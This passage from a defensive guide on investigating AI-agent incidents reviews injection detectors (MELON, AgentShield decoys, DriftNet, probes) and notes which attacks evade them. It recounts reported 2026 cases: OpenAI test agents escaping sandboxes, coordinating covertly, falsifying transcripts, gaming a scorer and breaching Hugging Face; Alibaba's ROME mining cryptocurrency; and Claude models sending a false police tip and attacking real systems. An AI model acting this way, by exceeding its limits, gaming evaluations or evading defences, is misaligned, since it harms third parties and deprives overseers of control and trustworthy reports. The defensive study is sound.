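A replay test usually needs a suspect passage, but *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the outside text and removes the user's request instead. If the agent makes the same tool call without knowing what the user wanted, the outside text probably led to it. MELON checks each call before the software carries it out, though responders with a saved context could presumably use the same method afterwards.

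At each step, MELON works as follows:

1. The agent chooses its next tool calls as usual.
2. A second copy receives all the tool results so far in a single block. In place of the user's request, it gets a neutral one to summarise the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. MELON stores every tool call the second copy requests, including those from earlier steps.
4. It compares each of the agent's new calls with all the stored ones. It turns both into embeddings and measures how similar they are.
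5. If any pair has a similarity above 0.8, MELON stops the agent.

MELON has to store the calls because the two copies can act at different times. The agent may finish some of the user's work before it follows the hidden text, while the second copy has no other task and follows it at once. Comparing only the tool calls also cut the strongest attack's success rate to 0.95%, from 17.33% when the researchers compared the full responses, including the wording around the calls.

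In the white-line case, both copies would probably try to change Marlow Paper's account, and MELON would stop the update. An old template contains no instruction, so the second copy would probably just summarise it, and MELON would not raise an alarm. The bug in the search tool could trigger an alarm, however, because Marlow Plastics' genuine notice requests an update and both copies would receive the wrong supplier number beside it. MELON can help separate actions requested in a text from those the model chose, but such a request may be legitimate.

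The researchers tested MELON on AgentDojo's simulated tasks, with 629 attack cases and four styles of attack. The attacks' average success rate across the styles fell from 16.06% to 0.24% with GPT-4o, from 15.78% to 0.95% with o3-mini and from 28.50% to 1.27% with Llama 3.3 70B. The extra run roughly doubled the cost of using the model. When nobody was attacking, it also cut the share of tasks GPT-4o completed from 80.41% to 68.04%.

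MELON's false positive rate with GPT-4o was 9.28%, or nine of the 97 ordinary tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks, not errors. That is fair for an unknown website, but the payment agent's job is to act on outside documents, so an invoice with the words "please pay by Friday" might be enough to set off an alarm.

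They also examined 66 attacks that got past MELON on the three models. In 73%, the attacker's goal needed only a written reply, such as advice to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. In another 15%, the agent already had some of the information the attacker wanted, while the second copy made a call to fetch it again. In the rest, the agent made up either the information or a tool.

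MELON did less well in later tests by Wang and colleagues, who ran it with GPT-4o mini for their survey of prompt injection, on tasks in which the agent has to use what it reads. It cut attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool to almost zero. It made no significant difference when the attack changed a detail such as an account number, fed the agent false facts so that it took the wrong branch of a decision, or corrupted a calculation. Hidden text that got the payment agent to pay the right invoice into the wrong account would be an attack of the kind MELON missed. Runs with MELON also took 192% of the normal time.

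AttriGuard, a 2026 method, reduces the attacker's influence instead of the user's. According to *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), it reruns the agent with the outside text altered to weaken its control over the agent, and checks whether the tool call still occurs. This is close to an automatic replay test.

### Decoys

Responders can also learn about an incident's cause from traps set beforehand. Security teams have long used honeypots, which are fake servers or files that nobody has an honest reason to touch. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) puts similar traps among an agent's tools.

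Two of AgentShield's three layers are decoys. One consists of three fake tools that appear to export all user data, send data to an attacker's server and open an administrator's console, but only return an error. The other consists of five fake credentials, including a password and an access key, which AgentShield watches for in the agent's tool calls. The remaining layer is a declared baseline, an allowlist of approved values such as known bank accounts and email domains.

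Rassul and Rashid wrote 176 attack prompts in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish, and tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. The main test used 128 of the prompts in each of four simulated workplaces, for 512 runs per model. AgentShield raised an alarm in 25.8% to 36.5% of runs, depending on the model. They report that most of the attacks that raised no alarm failed because the models refused to follow them.

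The AgentShield paper reports that the system caught 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o mini (90.7%) and all 125 on GPT-5 mini. These totals are hard to reconcile with the paper's attack success rates of 10.0% for GPT-4o mini, which would mean about 51 successes in 512 runs, and 0.0% for GPT-5 mini, which would mean none. The larger totals may include runs in which the agent only began to follow the attacker. Until that is clear, the 90.7% and 100% are weak evidence of how many harmful attacks the system would catch.

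The decoys also contributed less to detection than the name "deception-based" suggests. The table shows how often two of the layers raised an alarm.

| Model | Fake tools | Allowlist |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 106 |

The planted credentials caught nothing in the standard tests, because the simulated agents never browsed the files that held them. They did catch attacks aimed specifically at stealing credentials.

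The remaining 48 prompts were written as if by an attacker who knew something about the traps. None evaded detection on the two OpenAI models, but five of 17 successful attacks evaded it on Llama and two of 24 on DeepSeek-V3. Llama sometimes put spaces in account numbers, which prevented an exact match against the allowlist. Some prompts included a warning that a tool was a trap, but agents across all the models still called fake tools 87 times.

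#### Could a malfunctioning agent touch a decoy?

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 ordinary, attack-free runs with GPT-4o mini, though with that many runs the true rate could still be as high as 0.79%. More importantly, Rassul and Rashid did not test malfunctioning agents. Their results show that a healthy agent rarely touches a decoy, but they don't rule out that a malfunctioning one would.

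A malfunction could also lead an agent to a decoy. An agent that keeps getting "permission denied" might try the administrator's console. A coding agent that needs a password might search the files and use the planted one. A faulty search tool might return a fake credential, and the agent might mistake it for a real one and use it. A tool whose name mentions an attacker's server is a better decoy in this respect, because an agent trying to complete a stuck task would have no obvious reason to choose it.

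A company can measure how often a malfunctioning agent touches decoys by adding them to scheduled test tasks and deliberately introducing faults, such as removing a permission, supplying an outdated template or making the search tool return the wrong supplier. If the agent touches a decoy in 3% of these runs, the company can use that rate to decide how much weight to give the alarm. Without such a test, a touched decoy is still good evidence that the agent left its task, and responders should check the context for text that directed it to the decoy.

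An untouched decoy is only weak evidence against prompt injection. The thief needed only the ordinary tool for updating suppliers, so the white text would not have triggered the fake tools or credentials. The allowlist would have stopped the theft if changes to a supplier's account had to match a list the agent couldn't edit. Rassul and Rashid accept that an attacker who uses only approved tools and values will get past every layer.

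### Finding the step where a run turned

After a long run, responders may not know which of 200 tool results to suspect. DriftNet is designed to find where the attack entered from the log alone, without rerunning the agent. It gives each step one of four labels: benign, injection point (the agent read the attacker's text), hijacked (the action served the attacker) or failed injection (the agent read an attack and resisted it).

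In one of its training examples, a banking agent looks up the fees on a loan, and the result includes a supposed policy that applicants must send sensitive information to an outside address for verification. This step is the injection point. In the next step, which is hijacked, the agent adds that address as a beneficiary.

DriftNet converts each step to an embedding and adds four simple facts about the action, including whether it involves an email address outside the user's known contacts. A small neural network then processes all the steps together, because an agent may read the attacker's text, carry on with its work and act on the text several steps later.

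Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained and tested DriftNet on AgentDrift, their own collection of 12,536 simulated runs. The collection is unrelated to the study of financial advisers of the same name. In 1,722 test runs on tasks absent from training, DriftNet caught 98.5% of successful attacks and identified the exact injection point in 98.7%. It flagged 1.5% of benign runs, 2.9% of harmless runs designed to look suspicious, and none of the 218 attacks that the agent resisted. It did slightly worse when the agent delayed acting on the text, finding the exact injection point in 94.9% of those runs.

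Separating resisted attacks from successful ones is valuable because a detector that only reads incoming text can't do it. But these figures come from favourable conditions. One language model generated every run, the runs had between three and 11 steps, and no attacker tried to evade the detector. Someone who knew only which simulated world of companies and people a run came from could also have guessed whether it was compromised with 86.9% accuracy. The researchers argue that this can't explain how DriftNet finds the exact step.

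The labels are a bigger limitation for telling a compromise from a malfunction, because the collection contains attacked runs and healthy ones but none in which the agent went wrong by itself. If the payment agent overwrote Marlow Paper's record because of an old template, DriftNet would have to label the step either benign or hijacked, and both would be wrong. Its output is best used to choose a passage for a replay test.

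### Reading the model's internal state

Some methods, such as PVDetector, look for evidence of an attack inside the model. A common approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to separate attacked inputs from clean ones. A probe could in principle show whether the model had registered the white line, but only if we know what the probe detects.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, tested this with a small model that reads screenshots of web pages. They added a banner with a malicious instruction to some of the screenshots and trained a probe to tell these from clean ones. The probe achieved an AUC of 0.998, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one.

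They then changed the contents of the banner while keeping its size, position, font and colour, and used the same probe without retraining it.

| Banner | AUC against clean pages | AUC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

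The probe gave gibberish the same score as an attack. It had mostly learned to detect a banner with writing on it. The 0.718 result is compatible with some sensitivity to meaning, and Li and colleagues do not claim that the probe ignored content. They used one model, only 20 test runs and five harmless instructions.

They found a different flaw when they put the malicious text in page code or tool results. The probe's AUC there was only 0.705 and 0.771, while a classifier that used four simple facts, such as how much longer the input was than its clean twin, scored 1.000. Every attacked input was longer than its twin, so length alone was enough to separate them. A real investigation has no clean twin to compare with, so this advantage would disappear.

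Other results suggest that probes do worse outside the laboratory. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on 18 datasets and compared ordinary testing with a stricter test that excluded the test dataset from training. Across four models, ordinary testing gave AUCs 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points higher. David, Fomin and LeVi, in *Latent Undertow*, found that about three common typing errors per message cut one probe's detection rate by 12.0 points at a false positive rate of 1%, even though such errors barely affect the model's replies.

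A company therefore shouldn't use a probe's score alone to decide whether the payment agent was compromised. If it does use a probe, it can follow Li and colleagues' method and compare the score for the white line with the scores for gibberish and a genuine notice of the same length.

### Tracing a fault when there is no attacker

If nobody attacked the agent, responders still have to find the step that went wrong, a task researchers call failure attribution. Pinjari and Saint-Germain list several resources for it, including Who&When, a benchmark for failures in multi-agent systems, and TrajAD, which locates a single mistaken step. Because these deal with errors and DriftNet's labels cover only attacks, a company that doesn't yet know the cause would need both kinds of tool.

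A replay test can also help if responders correct a step instead of removing a passage. Suppose the search tool returned the wrong supplier number, and the agent changes Marlow Paper's record in 19 of 20 unchanged replays. If it never does so when the search result contains the correct number, and updates Marlow Plastics' record instead, that is strong evidence that the search tool was at fault.

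But deleting the notice from Marlow Plastics would also bring the count down to zero, because the agent would have no reason to update anything. A responder who tried only that experiment could correctly report that an outside document had caused the payment agent to redirect £18,400. The company might then spend weeks investigating an honest supplier while the search tool kept returning the wrong number.

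## Incidents in which the first diagnosis was uncertain or wrong

Like the invented company that investigates an honest supplier, real companies have followed wrong leads. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in by an unknown attacker. OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers.

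### OpenAI's early warnings

That summer, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. The agents lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. They worked in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet, but they could install software packages from an internal server.

According to OpenAI, agents gained administrator rights on that server on 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan that shows which services on a network accept connections. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run. They also saw that the agents were using the package server to leave one another messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

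The responders had correctly identified the source of the problem but misjudged how serious it was. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, though the setting may have influenced it. A port sweep by the payment agent would be alarming, but an agent in a hacking test is supposed to probe systems, and a learned baseline for such tests would include many scans. A declared rule would have been more useful because each agent had an assigned target, so a scan of anything else was suspicious however common scanning was.

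Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the package server and it stopped working. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account, unfamiliar storage areas, altered settings and add-ons that could run commands. They concluded that the server was compromised at administrator level. The agents had by then held administrator rights for nine days, and responders discovered this only because of an outage that could easily have been an ordinary fault.

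OpenAI took the server offline, preserved its contents, revoked the agents' credentials and put a rebuilt server into service. It reported the flaw to the server software's developer on 6 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

Rebuilding the compromised server removed the old messages but left other causes of the behaviour in place. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from this group, so being stuck seems to have driven much of the behaviour. The research model responsible for most of the later damage had also trained while earlier agents were exchanging messages on the server. OpenAI believes this training reinforced the habit of looking for other agents in this way.

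An internal team at OpenAI had noticed the messages in late May, together with forbidden internet access, and so had the responders on 27 June. But OpenAI reports that the messages and their significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response on 5 and 6 July. Those leaders may have had a sound diagnosis of the server but lacked the evidence that would have led them to ask about the agents.

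### Hugging Face's unknown attacker

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems and took credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion from a combination of security signals, which it sorts with a language model. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system ran from start to finish.

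Investigators had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. They first tried to analyse it with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines, and used it to reconstruct the timeline and list the affected credentials in hours. Hugging Face says this work would usually have taken days.

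Hugging Face correctly concluded that AI agents had carried out the attack, and noticed that their software resembled a security research tool and ran in many short-lived sandboxes. It didn't know which model the agents used, but suggested that it was either a commercial model with its restrictions bypassed or an open model without restrictions. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

Both suggestions fit a person deliberately attacking the company. The log would also fit an AI developer's test that had escaped its limits, since such tests also run security software in large numbers of short-lived sandboxes. In hindsight, this pattern was a good clue to the source, but criminals can use the same software, and a list of actions doesn't show whether anyone intended them.

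Assuming there was an attacker may also have affected how investigators read the log. Hugging Face writes that its analysis separated real damage from "decoy activity". Some of that activity may have been failed experiments, or one agent repeating another's work, rather than attempts to mislead.

### How the two investigations met

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, apparently without suspecting its own agents. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts associated with the package server. Responders traced this to ExploitGym too and began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert, but they still had no sign of a connection with Hugging Face.

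This alert led OpenAI to discover its role in the attack on Hugging Face, but the activity behind it was aimed at OpenAI's own systems and played no part in that attack. If the agents had not targeted those systems that day, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role, or Hugging Face might have discovered it first.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files they had preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had been using. They contacted Hugging Face about replacing the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had also come across the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's package server. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same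 incident.

The shared credentials were the weakest of the three matches. The agents had found some Hugging Face users' credentials on public web pages, where others could have copied them. The storage account was better evidence, although its login details had also leaked. The hostname was the hardest to explain as a coincidence because it belonged to OpenAI.

The hostname showed only that the attack had passed through OpenAI's server. An outside hacker who had taken over that server could have left the same trace. Investigators needed the transcripts of what each agent had read, written and done to establish that the agents had acted without such a hacker.

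OpenAI announced on 21 July that it was responsible. The match had come 23 days after the first alert, nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

### An intrusion for one company and a malfunction for the other

Learning the attacker's real identity did not change which vulnerabilities Hugging Face had to fix, because outsiders had still entered its systems without permission and taken credentials. The lack of criminal intent mattered mainly to law enforcement and to anyone trying to predict what would happen to the stolen data.

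For OpenAI, the event was a malfunction, because the company had told its agents to attack assigned test software and they attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. The event also fits the October 2026 definition of a control incident, since the agents broke through the controls on their task without direction from the operator or an adversary.

The best outside evidence for this is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack, despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

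One agent acted as a coordinator and assigned others work, much of it aimed at tricking the software that scored the test. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator.

A responder who had the context of only one of those nine agents could easily have mistaken the case for an indirect prompt injection. The context would contain a message from an unknown sender asking for something the operator never wanted, followed by the agent's attempt to do it. A replay test might even confirm that the agent would not have acted without the message. To classify the case correctly, the responder would have to find out that the sender was another OpenAI agent and that no adversary was directing it.

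The two companies' investigations established who carried out the attack more firmly than why. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. METR found that, within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built that check.

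#### Gaps in the public evidence

METR's work doesn't confirm OpenAI's account of the early alerts, so OpenAI is the only source for what responders concluded on 27 June. The agreed period for that work began on 26 June, but almost all the transcripts METR read were from 7 July or later, and OpenAI's own investigation was outside the work's scope.

The transcripts were imperfect evidence too, because agents had falsified some entries in about 7% of those METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. METR also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

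Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outside readers can't fully check whether the agents' actions were uninstructed. The agents recognised that they were exceeding their task, which is strong evidence in OpenAI's favour, but the prompt's exact wording would show how clearly the company had set the limits.

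### Alibaba's ROME

A team at Alibaba had a similar surprise while using reinforcement learning to train ROME, an openly available agent model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. *Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on ROME, says the team met urgently early one morning after a firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

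The team first treated this as a conventional security incident, suspecting misconfigured controls on outgoing traffic or a break-in by an outsider. A break-in was a reasonable suspicion because attackers often use powerful computers to mine cryptocurrency. But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing.

The engineers then compared the times of the firewall alerts with their records of the training runs. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. When they read the model's logs for those episodes, they found that the agent itself had opened a remote connection to an outside address and used the servers' processors for mining, although the task prompts called for neither.

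The matching times are stronger evidence if the suspect episodes took up little of the day. If they took up 10% of it and there were five independent alerts, the chance that all five fell within the episodes by accident would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If they took up 95%, the chance would be 77%, and the match would be almost no evidence. *Let It Flow* doesn't report these figures or how long the search took. The logs are stronger evidence than the timing because they contain the agent's requests for the actions that caused the traffic.

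The report attributes the behaviour to side effects of reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but the published account doesn't fully exclude an attack. It rules out the task prompts as the source of the instructions but doesn't mention a search of the other material the agent read. Some of ROME's training tasks came from public code repositories, which can contain hidden instructions to mine cryptocurrency. The team knew of this danger and later put malicious files into test repositories to train the model to resist them. Searching the files from the suspect episodes, or replaying the episodes with those files removed, would have made the diagnosis much more certain.

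### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

On 18 July 2026, while OpenAI's agents were still undiscovered, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on a police site that collects information about open cases.

The model filled in the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to remember seeing somebody in the area who matched "the description", though the page contained no description of the killer. The website's records list the message as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

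The spam label prevented a wasted investigation, but it also meant that nobody asked where the tip had come from. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the site's records and called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Fortune doesn't say when Anthropic first noticed the tip, so it is unclear how much of the delay came before Anthropic noticed it and how much came after.

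Without Anthropic's notice, the police could hardly have identified the cause, because a prankster, a spam program or a hijacked agent could have sent the same few sentences. Anthropic had evidence the police lacked, since it knew what task it had given the model and could examine the run.

Like the careless finance manager's rule about bank details, Anthropic's instructions for this run were incomplete. They forbade the model to sign in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give out personal details or make destructive submissions, but Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". Nobody asked for a false murder tip, though somebody did ask the model to perform tasks on whatever page it reached. The incomplete instructions and the model's decision to invent a witness both contributed. This makes the tip a malfunction, but it is less clear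 that the model submitted the form without being told to.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) groups several such cases into four kinds. Models submitted sensitive forms, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, got around limits on a web-reading tool, and reached data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It withholds the organisations' names and some details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so its diagnoses are harder for outsiders to check.

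#### An earlier explanation that was incomplete

Anthropic had already revised its account of some more serious incidents. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models had been told they were in a simulation.

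Anthropic's first count of incidents was too low. It had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic staff came across them in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

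The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The January case took seven months to find mainly because nobody had looked at the right transcripts, rather than because of how the evidence was interpreted.

The faulty connection explained how the models reached real systems, but the models might also have behaved badly if they had known the systems were real. Researchers tested this by changing one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, much as in a replay test. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. At least in that case, the model's own choices were part of the cause, and fixing the network connection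 would not have removed that part.

### What the investigations had in common

The table compares the main cases. The times start from different events, so they don't rank how well each organisation responded.

| Who investigated | First conclusion | What changed it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A hacking test that could continue, then a compromised server | Hugging Face's matching credentials, hostname and storage account | 23 days from the first alert |
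| Hugging Face | An attack by an unknown party's AI agents | OpenAI's findings | 4 days from its disclosure |
| Alibaba | Wrong network settings or an outside intruder | Alert times that matched training episodes, then the model's logs | Not published |
| Philadelphia police | None, because the site had marked the tip as spam | Anthropic's notice | 81 days from the tip |

Each case had at least one record that the agent didn't write. Alibaba had its firewall alerts, the police had the website's tip records, and Hugging Face had its security data. These records showed that something had happened, but somebody had to connect them to a record of what an agent was doing at the time. One team at Alibaba had both kinds of record, but in the other cases they belonged to different organisations that couldn't see each other's records.

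On 19 July, less than three hours after OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its alert, agents read a large store of passwords and keys that included credentials for the tool's own sensors. OpenAI doesn't report any tampering with the tool. But if the agents had taken those credentials a month earlier, investigators would have had to ask whether a period without alerts meant that nothing had happened or that the agents had tampered with the tool.

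#### Baselines

None of the four organisations describes a baseline of an agent's normal tool calls for each task. Hugging Face's system for detecting unusual activity on its own network worked within days. OpenAI's July alert also depended on some idea of which account activity was normal. Alibaba's firewall used declared rules, which caught the traffic even though the agent was new and still changing as it trained.

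A learned baseline would have been difficult to build for the Philadelphia run because each page was random and the model invented its own task. The only practical baseline was a set of declared rules, and Anthropic had some. Another rule requiring a person to approve any message to an outside organisation would have stopped the tip.

#### What would have shortened the search

Labelling outgoing traffic would probably have helped most. If a system outside the sandbox had labelled every connection with the number of the run that made it, Alibaba's engineers could have gone straight from a firewall alert to the right run. OpenAI's responders could have found every run that contacted Hugging Face as soon as they read about the break-in. Labels would not have explained the agents' behaviour, and agents that took over the labelling system could have falsified them.

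Sharing technical details sooner might have saved several days. Hugging Face's public notice described the attacker's methods but did not include the hostname that later identified OpenAI's server. Victims often have good reasons to withhold such details during an investigation, but Hugging Face could have given OpenAI the hostname privately on 17 July, if by then it had found the hostname and recognised it as OpenAI's.

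Reading the agents' reasoning could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company developed the monitoring after it knew what to look for. Another alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and on 27 June the run continued even though responders had an alert and a largely correct explanation.

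### The opposite mistake

In all three companies' accounts, the agents malfunctioned with no adversary directing them, although Alibaba's evidence leaves some doubt. None describes the opposite mistake, in which responders first take a prompt injection for a fault. The nearest case is Grok's behaviour in May 2025, which outsiders first took for a bug, but which xAI blamed on an employee who had edited the chatbot's instructions directly.

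Injections may be mistaken for faults more often than the known cases suggest, because such a mistake could easily stay hidden. If the payment agent's company decided that the model had misread Marlow Paper's invoice, it would correct the record, tighten the agent's instructions and close the case. OpenAI learned what had happened because Hugging Face had kept its own evidence and could compare it. Marlow Paper would notice that £18,400 had not arrived, but it would have no record of what the agent had read.

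## Responding before the cause is known

On the morning after the theft, about 40 more invoices are waiting for the payment agent. Whatever made it change Marlow Paper's bank account could make it change another supplier's. Brennen (2026) warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, where the warning appears, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it is deployed, setting out what to do with the system during those weeks.

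Many companies probably have no such plan. *Thought for the week* (Hengesbaugh, 2026), an opinion piece by a data and cybersecurity lawyer, says that few organisations have updated their response plans to cover AI incidents.

### Limit, preserve, investigate

For the payment agent, a sensible order of work would be:

1. At the tool gateway, block the agent from changing supplier records, scheduling payments and sending email outside the company.
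2. Hold any payments it has already scheduled, and ask the bank to try to recover the £18,400.
3. Pause the agent between steps without closing its software.
4. Copy its context, memory and settings, along with the outside records.
5. Investigate the cause, working from the copies.
6. Fix the cause, test the agent and restart it.

The company can take the first three steps before it knows the cause, because the agent can do harm only through its permissions, whether it is acting on a thief's instruction, a faulty search result or its own judgement. But a thief who has stolen the agent's credentials might be able to get around the gateway, so the company should also cancel those credentials and issue new ones.

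Pausing an agent can also cause losses or harm. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers respond to incidents, advises companies to decide in advance what they can isolate without breaking production and what they would lose by doing nothing. If a clerk can pay a day's invoices for £200 and another misdirected payment would cost £18,400, pausing the agent is worthwhile when the chance of another such loss that day is above about 1.1%. The calculation would be different for an agent that assigns ambulances, because pausing it could itself do harm.

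Some of this can happen automatically. In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on adopting AI agents. They recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. In the earlier example of a million runs a year, the baseline raised about 29 alerts a day, nearly all of them false. Shutting down the agent each time would make it useless, but blocking only changes to bank details, and only for the run that triggered the alert, would disrupt very little of its work.

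### Shutting down too early or too late

The agent's full context may exist only in the working memory of the software that runs it, so closing that software can erase anything the company's logs leave out. The agent's files may also disappear, because many agents work in temporary environments that the system deletes when a task ends. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend this kind of single-use infrastructure where possible, partly to prevent agents from coordinating without permission. If an alert is open, a company that follows this advice should copy the environment before deleting it.

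Containment can also destroy evidence. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, suggests containment measures for a model with memory that include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history. If a false note had redirected the payment to Marlow Paper, a reset would delete the note and possibly the record of when the agent wrote it. The framework also tells responders to make forensic copies before containment, but somebody in a hurry could easily miss that.

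Waiting for complete copies before doing anything is also risky. OpenAI's on-call staff let a hacking test continue on 27 June, and its agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. A company can avoid this dilemma by restricting the agent before altering it. Blocking a tool at the gateway can come first because it leaves the context and memory unchanged. Resetting memory, changing the instructions or switching models should wait until the copies exist.

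Brennen says a response policy should cover "surveillance vs. interdiction", that is, when to watch a suspect agent and when to stop it. The company could do some of both by letting a copy of the payment agent continue with dummy connections to the bank and the supplier database. If the copy tries to change a second supplier's account, the responders learn something and nobody loses money. But an attacker who expects a payment may disappear when none arrives.

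### What to copy

Responders should save the context first because it is usually the easiest to lose. They need the whole text, including the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and any summary the software made when the context ran out of space. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that they also need the model's raw output, because a rerun may produce something different.

The agent's saved notes and the times it wrote them come next, along with the settings and exact version of the model that answered. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre includes plugin changes among the records that a company can lose by not planning ahead. For the payment agent, records of plugin changes would show whether a currency converter's description had changed the week before.

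The outside records are the gateway's logs, the supplier database's history, the email server's logs and the bank's records. Responders should keep the original email and PDF as well as the text the agent extracted, because only the original shows that the line was white. They should also suspend automatic deletion and ask the model provider to keep its logs. Copying these records creates a new collection of private information, and the Cloud Security Alliance recommends treating such logs as archives of sensitive data.

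Brennen also calls for chain-of-custody instructions, which cover who has handled each piece of evidence. A responder would record who made each copy and when, and store each copy's hash somewhere the agent can't write. If the case reaches the police or an insurer, the company can show that nobody altered the invoice after it was copied.

### How the evidence combines

Suppose the responders find hostile text in the context, and the agent doesn't make the update when they replay the run without that text. Both findings point to an attack. Their combined weight depends on how common attacks are and how often each finding would turn up without one.

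The alerts from the million runs included 9.5 compromises and 600 malfunctions. Healthy runs can be excluded here because money is missing. Suppose responders find hostile text in 95% of compromises and 2% of malfunctions, and the replay test is positive in 90% of compromises and 3% of malfunctions. These rates are invented too.

| Evidence so far | Compromises | Malfunctions | Probability of compromise |
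|---|---|---|---|
| An alert and real harm | 9.5 | 600 | 1.6% |
| Hostile text as well | 9.0 | 12 | 43% |
| A positive replay test as well | 8.1 | 0.36 | 96% |

The same calculation in odds is:

odds of compromise = (9.5 / 600) × (0.95 / 0.02) × (0.90 / 0.03) ≈ 22.6

This is a probability of 22.6 / 23.6, or about 96%. If hostile text is the only evidence, a malfunction is still slightly more likely than a compromise, because malfunctions were much more common to begin with.

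The 96% is too high because multiplying the ratios treats the two findings as independent. It assumes the replay test would be positive in only 3% of the 12 malfunctions in which responders found hostile text. But the replay works by removing the text they found, so one error can produce both results. With the faulty search tool, for example, a responder might mistake Marlow Plastics' genuine notice for a forgery. Removing the notice would stop the update, so the replay would also be positive.

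Suppose three of the 12 malfunctions involve this mistake, and the replay is positive in all three. Adding 3% of the other nine gives 3.27 malfunctions with a positive replay instead of 0.36, and the probability of compromise falls to 71%. The findings may also be linked among the compromises, but even if the replay were positive in every compromise with hostile text, the probability would rise only to 73%.

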